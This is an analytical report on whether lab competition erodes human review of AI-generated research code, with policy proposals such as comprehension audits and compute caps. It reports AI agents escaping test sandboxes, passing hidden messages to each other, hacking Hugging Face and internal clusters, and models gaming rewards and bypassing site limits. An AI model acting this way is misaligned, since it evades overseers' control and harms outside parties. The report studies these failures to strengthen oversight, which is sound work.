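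The larger open-source study is of limited use for this purpose. Many of its projects belong to companies that sell AI, and Bodkin and colleagues chose some of the organisations from a list of AI companies that had raised more than $100 million. These companies may feel the same pressure as the leading labs. The study also has no comparison group of projects outside AI, so it can't separate the effects of the AI race from those of better coding tools.

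Comments per 1,000 lines on changes with no sign of AI fell from 2.9 to 1.8 between October 2025 and June 2026, declining in every month but one. This gradual decline is weak evidence that the cause is a steadily growing amount of code rather than a series of rushed launches. But the figures combine 224 organisations, so a short drop in review at any one of them would not show up.

A better test would compare the labs with similar projects that had no close rivals. Suppose both start with 4 comments per 1,000 lines of code, and the amount of code per reviewer grows equally in both. If comments fell to 2 in the projects without rivals and to 1.2 at the labs, causes common to both would explain the fall from 4 to 2. Competition might explain the labs' further fall to 1.2, but so might another difference, such as the labs having better AI reviewers.

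Even this comparison could underestimate the effect of competition. Labs compete partly to sell coding agents, and those agents increase the amount of code in projects that face no such competition. Competition among a few companies could therefore reduce review everywhere. An equal decline in both groups also wouldn't show that the labs were free of competitive pressure. They might have a stronger reason to cut review but also more money to hire reviewers, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

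When review shrinks even in projects without rivals, an agreement to slow down may do less to restore it. If the main problem is that reading code is tedious or that people trust the models too much, researchers might keep skimming even after every lab had slowed down. If the main problem is a shortage of reviewers, a slower pace would help only if labs used it to reduce how much code each reviewer has to read.

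### Direct evidence that rivals are the reason

Many people who have worked at the labs say competition or commercial pressure has weakened safety, but they rarely mention human review of research. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, said when he left in 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, another safety researcher who left, called the labs' pursuit of advanced AI a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). Leike blamed the company's priorities. Competition may have influenced them, but a company can put products first without a close rival.

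William Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about highly advanced AI. He wanted independent oversight and mandatory outside testing. His testimony is evidence of distrust from someone who had seen the company's decisions, but it dates from before agents wrote most of the labs' code.

More recent testimony is clearer about the race. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said that nobody yet knew how to control the fast-improving systems safely, and that the problem might not be solved in time "if we keep racing". The labs' leaders describe similar pressure in Axios' *Labs are begging for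 someone to slow the AI race* (2026), where they appear to face a choice between falling behind if they slow down and risking loss of control if they go ahead. None of these accounts describes a manager cutting human review because a competitor was close.

Shortened safety testing is the closest thing to a direct example. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to examine new models from months to days. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The dispute was about tests of finished models before release, but a lab and its critics would probably give the same two explanations if the lab cut human review of its research.

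The motive is less clear in a later dispute over safeguards. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the protections against misalignment that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was ambiguous. Even if the Midas Project was right, OpenAI could have left out the protections because it was in a hurry, because they were expensive, or because it thought the framework didn't require them.

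Anthropic publicly cited less careful rivals as a reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. This is good evidence that competition can change what a lab promises about safety. But the policy had never required a person to read each piece of research code.

There is therefore little direct evidence that rivals have caused labs to cut human review. A shortage of reviewers' time is a better supported explanation, because the amount of code per person has grown quickly and researchers say they can't keep up. Competition is still a plausible reason for that growth, particularly at labs whose leaders openly worry about falling behind.

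A lab's own records could test more directly whether rivals are the reason. For each change, the lab would need to know how long a person spent reading it, how many other changes were waiting, and whether a rival had just released a model or was about to. If reviewers spent less time on similar changes when a rival was close, even with no more changes waiting than usual, better models and scarce reviewers would be poor explanations for the shorter reviews. If reading time depended only on how many changes were waiting, the lab would still need to find out why it had let so many pile up.

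## What halting or restricting research cost labs in 2026

Competition gives a lab a strong reason to cut human review only if delays from review set the lab back substantially. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their research in 2026, which gives some direct evidence of how much delays hurt a lab. The best-documented case is OpenAI's pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

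### The attack and the pause

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were meant to work without internet access but could use an internal service for installing software. They found flaws in that service, used it to reach the internet, and left messages on it for one another. In July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for solutions to the test. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

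A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day the company connected them to the attack. It shut down the service that ran the isolated computing environments used in training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the affected work project by project to decide what could safely resume.

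On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and confined it to more secure research environments. By August 18, smaller training runs and tests were under way, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra projects were also waiting to move to the secure environments, with priority given to safety research. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

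OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 45 days after the shutdown. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier it would otherwise have come out. If the paused large run was for a later model, some of the delay would appear only when that model came out.

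The pause was also not enough. On September 20, another agent got out of its test environment and sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, this time until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. Making research safe after the July attack therefore took more than two weeks.

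### Where the computing power went

In the week after the August 7 restriction, OpenAI cut the reinforcement learning hardware assigned to Astra-class models by a further 59.2% and raised the amount assigned to other models by 17.2%. About 85% of the freed hardware went to those other models.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the hardware. The restriction freed about 15% of the total, and other models took up about 13%, so overall use fell by only about 2%.

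The lab may still have lost more than 2% of its progress, because its researchers had presumably put Astra first in the belief that work on it was more useful. If an hour of computing was as useful on another model, the lab lost the equivalent of about 2% of the week's computing. If it was half as useful, the loss was about 9%, and if the replacement work was worthless, 15%. Even a 15% loss is much smaller than the 59.2% fall suggests.

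The figures also start from an unusual baseline, because the July 20 shutdown had already sharply reduced computing for reinforcement learning. Until August 6, most of the hardware running Astra experiments was being used to test security and safety improvements. The later fall therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary research the restrictions displaced, and more research was probably lost in the first two weeks than in the week after August 7.

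OpenAI's researchers still ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Some of this work may have helped Astra, the restricted model, because an experiment on an older model can test an idea that later goes into Astra.

Moving work in this way reduces what a lab loses by adopting a control, which should make the lab more willing to adopt it. A rule that keeps a dangerous model in secure environments can work even if the lab uses every spare chip for something else. But if a control is meant to slow AI progress so that safety research can catch up, moving work makes it less effective. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of progress should therefore also cover what labs do with the computing power that a control frees.

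A lab can move hardware off restricted research only if it has unrestricted work to run. OpenAI could use the hardware for its other models because the August 7 restriction didn't apply to them. If every experiment needed a check, no project would be exempt, although a lab could still run experiments that had passed while others waited.

### Two weeks compared with a lab's lead

A two-week halt reduces a lab's lead by two weeks if the lab stops completely and its rival continues at the same pace. That is two-thirds of a three-week lead but only about 8% of a six-month one. The lead shrinks by more if the rival is speeding up, as METR estimated Anthropic was. Judging whether OpenAI risked its position would require knowing how far ahead or behind it was in July.

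There is no good public measure of how far one top lab leads another, because the labs keep some of their best models private. In mid-August, for example, Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models at the time would have missed both that model and Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

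SmarterX gives an expected lag of six to twelve months, which seems to be how far openly available models trail the leading ones. The two-week pause was 4% to 8% of that lag, so OpenAI probably had little to fear from developers of open models during it. The figure doesn't cover Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which could have been weeks ahead of OpenAI or behind it.

No rival clearly gained from the pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the most intelligent in the world and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. OpenAI has an interest in describing its product that way, but it was clearly still one of the leading labs. A small gain by a rival would also be hard to detect, since a model's release date depends on much more than two weeks of training.

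Anthropic was also poorly placed to benefit, because it had stopped some of its own work. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. It began the search on July 23 and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

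The two pauses covered different work, so their competitive effects didn't fully offset each other, but the summer is still a poor test of what happens when one lab stops and its closest rival doesn't. The timing is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to take that risk. It shut down its training service three days before Anthropic began its search, and Anthropic did not announce its own training pause until the end of August. OpenAI can't have been counting on Anthropic to stop too, unless the companies had a private understanding.

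Stopping may even have had some commercial value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. She describes them as competing to appear careful about safety without slowing so much that customers left. Investors may well prefer a lab that stops for two weeks after an attack to one that carries on, but they would have much less reason to reward two days of careful reading that nobody outside the company knew about.

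### Why a halt may be easier to accept than a routine check

Pauses after attacks are rare, but review takes time in every research cycle. In the earlier example of an automated lab, review took up 71% of each cycle, or about 260 days a year. If each cycle included five days of computing, review would take up 26%, or about 94 days a year. Both figures are well above the 14 days lost to a complete two-week halt, so a lab could accept several halts a year and still find routine review too slow.

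OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system, which runs routine automated checks, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Programs inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

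Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of hardware and its progress is proportional to how much of it goes to research. If monitored models would otherwise account for a fifth of the lab's computing, monitoring them takes about 4% of the hardware, equivalent to losing 14 days a year, or one complete two-week halt. If they would otherwise account for half, the loss is 33 days, and monitoring would have to prevent more than two such halts a year to make up for the lost time. It might have to prevent even more if the halts are partial, since much of the hardware would stay in use during them.

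A lab that considered only its own lost time might therefore prefer an occasional pause to constant monitoring. OpenAI nevertheless adopted the monitoring, probably because an attack on other companies harms it in ways beyond lost time. It later ran the system on records of the July attack and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

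This is evidence that a lab will pay a lot for a routine check, but not that it will keep people in the process. The monitoring adds computing costs but no delay, and people look only at what the AI flags.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring programs used to train models, faster than the company could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and faults began to accumulate faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes accidental training on the models' written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

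Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April, whereas the pressure argument implies that a lab in this position would let work through with less checking. The company rebuilt its review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. In late August, some high-risk environments were still out of use, awaiting human review.

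The freeze applied to changes, so training on environments already in use may have continued, and Anthropic does not say how much progress it lost. But the freeze lasted a month, twice as long as OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic accepted it partly because human checks had fallen behind. It is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading lab will sometimes slow its work so that human reviewers can keep up.

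Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

Other restrictions are narrower and probably less disruptive. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

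The main drawback of this restriction is probably less realistic testing, since a simulated website may not behave like a real one. Training can continue in the meantime. Anthropic's decision to cut access after such minor incidents suggests that labs will readily accept a restriction that doesn't delay the next model, so it is weak evidence about how they would treat checks that do.

### Whether labs stop before something goes wrong

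The halts and restrictions of 2026 had different triggers.

| When | Lab | What it stopped or undid | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was learning to cheat |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Faults accumulating faster than staff could fix them |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Agents' attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
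| July 23 | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, and later some training | Signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Astra work outside its most secure environments | Preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Another agent's escape from a test |
| October | Anthropic | Live web access in internal evaluations | Claude's unintended actions on real websites |

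Four of the seven cases followed actions outside the lab's own systems. The other three are evidence that labs can also act earlier. In February, for example, Anthropic noticed Claude writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It returned to a version of the model from before this behaviour and changed the environments that had encouraged it. Anthropic lost only three days, but it acted when nobody outside the company had been harmed or was demanding a halt.

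In the spring, months before it discovered that Claude had broken into outside systems, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. But it described most of these measures at the end of August, when it had good reason to want to appear careful, and a lab is more likely to publicise the times it stopped than the times it should have stopped but didn't.

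OpenAI's record before July 20 is worse. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded the software-installation service until it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. OpenAI paused training only after the agents had broken into another company.

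Competition may not have caused the delay. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were, and it has since clarified who must respond to warnings and who can stop a run. But a lab in less of a hurry might have investigated the May sighting more thoroughly, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether speed played a part.

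On balance, the events of 2026 count against the view that competition makes any halt too damaging for a lab. Both labs stopped important work for weeks, and OpenAI released a leading model soon afterwards. These events are much weaker evidence that labs will keep examining routine work, where the burden recurs and the warning signs may look as minor as they did in May. Anthropic's April freeze is the main exception, but it is a single case.

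The OpenAI researcher roon welcomed the pauses but wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of each company deciding for itself when to stop.

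## Whether rules binding every lab could preserve human checks

If labs cut human review because they fear their rivals, a rule requiring all of them to spend the same time on it should remove that reason. A lab that waited two days for a reviewer would not fall behind, because its rivals would be waiting too. In the race models, such a rule leaves everyone better off under some conditions. In practice, it would also have to bind every serious rival, cover research inside the labs as well as the products they release, and require that someone understand the work, not just approve it.

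### Equal delays and unequal losses

A rule that adds the same review time to every research cycle slows faster labs proportionally more. Suppose two labs' cycles last 0.8 and 1.6 days without review, so one lab is twice as fast as the other. If the rule adds two days of review to every cycle, the cycles last 2.8 and 3.6 days, and the faster lab is only 1.3 times as fast. A lab that is faster because it has better AI therefore has more reason to oppose the rule or to cheat.

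A rule also doesn't remove the gain from cutting review in secret. In the two-lab game, a lab that cuts review while its rival keeps it gets 60 instead of 47.5, so the expected penalty must exceed 12.5 to deter it. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty itself must exceed 50, which is half the value of winning the race. A lab that thinks its rival is cheating gains 18.5 by doing the same, so at that detection rate the penalty must exceed 74. If inspectors catch three cheats in four, a penalty of about 17 is enough in the first case and about 25 in the second.

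Violations of a sign-off rule are hard to detect because the lab's log shows the same approval whether or not the engineer read the change. An inspector would have to find out what the engineer knew about the change.

### Comprehension audits

In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors would question researchers about their own work. The auditors would work inside a lab for months, with access to its code, documents and plans, and would need as much technical skill as the researchers.

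Auditors would sample "contributions", pieces of research that someone is accountable for, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, a change to how a model learns, or a new dataset. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Auditors would pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of little human attention.

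The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study work they approved without understanding. They question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, but each important aspect of the work needs at least one person who can explain it. The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the work.

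The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject.

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its main choices |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | What happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does, which the team need not explain better than the rest of the field can |

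The engineer who approved the faster document program after reading only a summary would probably fail, because the top tier covers how code behaves and the engineer couldn't say what the program did with files that were slow to open. The bottom tier is realistic, but a team could explain all of its training code and pass without knowing whether the training had given the model unintended aims.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a gap by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The team must then stop developing the work, and the lab may not release or internally use any system that depends on it until the auditors confirm that someone understands the work. An executive becomes responsible for putting this right. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

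Penalties escalate if a unit fails repeatedly or a failure affects a critical system. The unit loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures are widespread, the lab must also revise its safety framework. Individuals face no punishment, which gives them less reason to bluff.

The escalation matters because the auditors examine so little of the work. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and auditors examine 22 at random. If a tenth of all contributions would fail, the auditors have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, which is enough to show that the lab has a problem. But a team that skips two days of reading on one contribution has only a 2.2% chance of having it audited. If a failure leads to a 30-day pause, the team saves two days and loses about 0.7 on average. The pause would have to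 last about 90 days before skipping stopped saving time on average, unless the failure also delayed other work or the auditors were good at spotting unread contributions.

No lab has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits and no binding penalties. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. For a large lab, 150 hours is very little. The main burden of a binding version would be the reading that researchers did to prepare for audits, which is what the audits are meant to encourage.

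One objection is that labs in a race would weaken the audits over time. Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and published reports would make this harder, and that labs also compete to appear safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues' reply is weaker if labs choose and pay their own auditors, because there are only a few leading labs and an audit firm that failed one could lose a large share of its business. They accept this and say a legal mandate under which labs couldn't pick their auditors would be a stronger safeguard.

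### Why measurements don't set a limit

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. One is a retrospective on what review missed, in which a lab would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs. For each, it would record whether and how a person had reviewed the work, how much AI had helped with the review, and which faults were found, when, and how serious they were.

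If serious faults were later found in 2% of the changes that people had read and 6% of those that nobody had read, review would seem useful. Its benefit could be larger than the gap between these rates, because staff probably choose to read the riskier changes. Neither rate would include undiscovered faults.

Other methods measure oversight more directly. A lab could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and count how often the lab's safeguards detected the sabotage. It could use software to track how much of the week researchers spend reviewing AI's work. It could also list what agents may do without human approval, although Chan and colleagues warn that such a list may not match practice, because people can easily grant exceptions or approve actions as a formality.

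A lab could publish all of these figures and still cut review. If the share of code that nobody read rose from 20% to 40%, the measure would show the increase but not whether 40% was too much. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection and therefore want an audit that a team can fail. Many of the measures also detect problems only after they happen. Companies would report most of the figures themselves, and they might understate their automation to avoid government intervention or count a quick glance as a review.

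Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could collect some of the data in a standard way, and that governments could set up confidential reporting. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, goes further, urging governments to require reports on automation and on the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote it, so the idea has some support inside the labs. Such reporting would help human review most if auditors could use it to decide where to look.

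### Compute caps and older models

A government could instead slow research directly, through rules that don't mention human review. Eli Lifland and three co-authors set out several ways to do this in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. They would have US companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers, and another 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

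The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

A cap like this would also make review a smaller share of the time each research cycle takes. In the earlier example with five days of computing per cycle, dropping review made an automated lab 1.34 times as fast. If the cap cut the lab's research compute to a tenth, so that the same experiments took 50 days, dropping review would make it only 1.04 times as fast. The lab might run smaller experiments instead, which would restore some of the incentive to drop review. But a wasted experiment would be a bigger loss when compute was scarce, so the lab would have its own reason to have someone read the code first.

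Lifland and his co-authors also suggest a delay rule as an alternative to the cap. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. That is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying. Staff could use those months to look for faults in the model before it helped build a successor, and the public would probably be using it by then.

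The delay would weaken the incentive to cut review, but by less than the cap would. If older agents made research work five times as fast instead of ten, and computing took no time, dropping review would make the lab 2.25 times as fast instead of 3.5 times.

According to the paper, the best system would limit risk itself. Several independent assessors with deep access would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Thorough human review could then help a lab stay under the limit, if the assessors believed it worked. The paper acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

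All of these rules apply to work inside the lab, but none requires a person to understand or even approve the research. They would give labs less reason to skip review, but labs could still skip it.

### Checking that rivals have stopped

Labs' leaders have said they would accept a joint slowdown if each could verify that the others were complying. It is easier to check that labs have paused than to check whether people carefully read AI work before approving it, because training a large model uses many chips. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and auditors with extensive access would check that they did.

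Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by stockpiling AI-generated training data. Under a partial cap, a company could also have a customer generate the data and send it back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. According to the project, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rules inside one country if the penalties were harsh, though auditors would be better. Bodkin and colleagues add that secret projects are hard to run at a large lab because managers track who uses large amounts of compute.

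Verification between countries is harder, since a government might tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware checks, such as devices that monitor network traffic between chips, or modifications that let chips run finished models but not train new ones. A device that detects a training run can't show whether anyone understood the code behind it. Without such tools, though, countries that wanted to pause quickly might have to switch off most of their AI chips. GovAI also recommends building verification tools before they are needed for an agreement.

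### The White House accord and state laws

The rules labs face now are much looser than these proposals. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In December, they agreed that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for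 finishing their work.

According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord therefore probably applies to activity inside the labs, where several of the year's break-ins began. But a lab could meet this aim with automated monitoring alone. The published commitments don't require a person to understand research code, or even to approve it. An auditor might question researchers, but a lab could also hire one who only confirmed that the monitoring software was running.

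Some auditors have complained about this too. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors in an opinion piece about what its headline calls the accord's giant loophole (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by another auditor for Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Without that protection, competition could weaken audits as it might weaken review at the labs. Both writers have a commercial interest in rules that favour established auditors, but the problem they describe is real. Schellman has already certified Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI management under an international standard, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that this standard covers whether processes exist, not whether staff understand their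 work.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. That would stop the six companies from dropping their commitments when a rival got close, but it would preserve human review only if the standards mentioned it.

Three US states have passed laws on safety frameworks for advanced AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Chan and colleagues quote California's law, which requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the provision they quote requires developers to describe an approach, and a lab could presumably describe one in which AI does nearly all the checking.

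ARI also says the Trump administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to prevent companies from releasing advanced models, but this doesn't restrict how labs use those models internally.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union can impose heavier penalties. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). For a lab with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Even a 1% chance of paying it would mean an expected cost of $15 million, three times what the code review before a $100 million training run saved in the earlier example. A fine that large could make labs keep review if the law required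 it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the office had sent both companies requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control".

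It is disputed whether the Act covers this work. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also questioned the extent of the EU's powers. An agent that leaves a test and attacks a real company is a borderline case. An engineer who approves unread training code inside the lab fits the exemption much better, so the Commission could win the argument about escaped agents and still have no power over ordinary research.

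Bodkin and colleagues cite a provision of the Act that high-risk AI systems must allow the people overseeing them to understand what the systems can and can't do, though it doesn't specify how well. The provision concerns people overseeing a system in use, and doesn't require researchers to understand the code they approve.

### Developers in other countries

A rule that binds only American labs could let Chinese developers catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that China might choose to slow down too, and that the United States could speed up again if China didn't. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because they learn so much from American models and methods. These are rough estimates from people who favour slowing down.

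In the example with five days of computing per cycle, review took up about 94 days a year. If Chinese labs skipped review and otherwise worked as fast as American ones, a four-month American lead would last about 16 months and an eight-month lead more than two and a half years. In the example without computing time, review took up about 260 days a year, and the lead would last six to eleven months. A review requirement for American labs alone could therefore work for a while, but probably not indefinitely if AI made everything except review very fast.

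### Red lines and formal approval

Another option is a red line, a limit that triggers a strong response from governments or developers if a lab crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would help. One professor expected that once AI could run the whole research cycle, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

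Even supporters of such rules saw problems with them. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, can stop reflecting the danger it is supposed to represent, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One lab researcher said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Timing is also difficult, because a limit can come too early and block useful research, or come too late to be useful.

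A rule requiring human approval also may not ensure that the approver understands the change. In 2024, a group of scientists meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An engineer who approved a change without reading it could claim to have met the approval part of that standard. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding meaningless, and see their audits as a way to give the declaration some force.

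Almost all the researchers in the survey favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on automation. This would help outsiders notice that human review was shrinking, but wouldn't stop a lab from cutting it. The survey is a limited guide to what researchers think now because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, some were recruited through personal contacts, and the interviews took place before AI took on most of the work it now does at the labs.

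The problem of vague limits is smaller for comprehension audits, because an auditor only has to judge whether someone can explain a particular piece of work, not define self-improvement. People could still disagree about what counts as a good enough explanation. Bodkin and colleagues would test this in their pilot by having auditors grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

### Time lost on useful research

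Some researchers in the survey worried that fixed limits would hold back valuable work. The AI Futures Project shares part of this concern, because a constant cap on research compute would cause most of its delay while AI was still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful than it would be later. The project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from the nine-month delay, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

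A rule could also require human review only for changes to training, changes to the software that monitors agents, and decisions to let staff use a new model. Self-interest gives labs little reason to keep human review of many of these decisions. A broader rule that required people to understand every change would prevent labs from using agents on anything like the present scale.

If one research cycle in ten included such a decision, review would average 0.2 days per cycle instead of two. In the example with five days of computing, it would take about 3% of the lab's time instead of 26%. The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly, which is hard when dangerous ones look routine.
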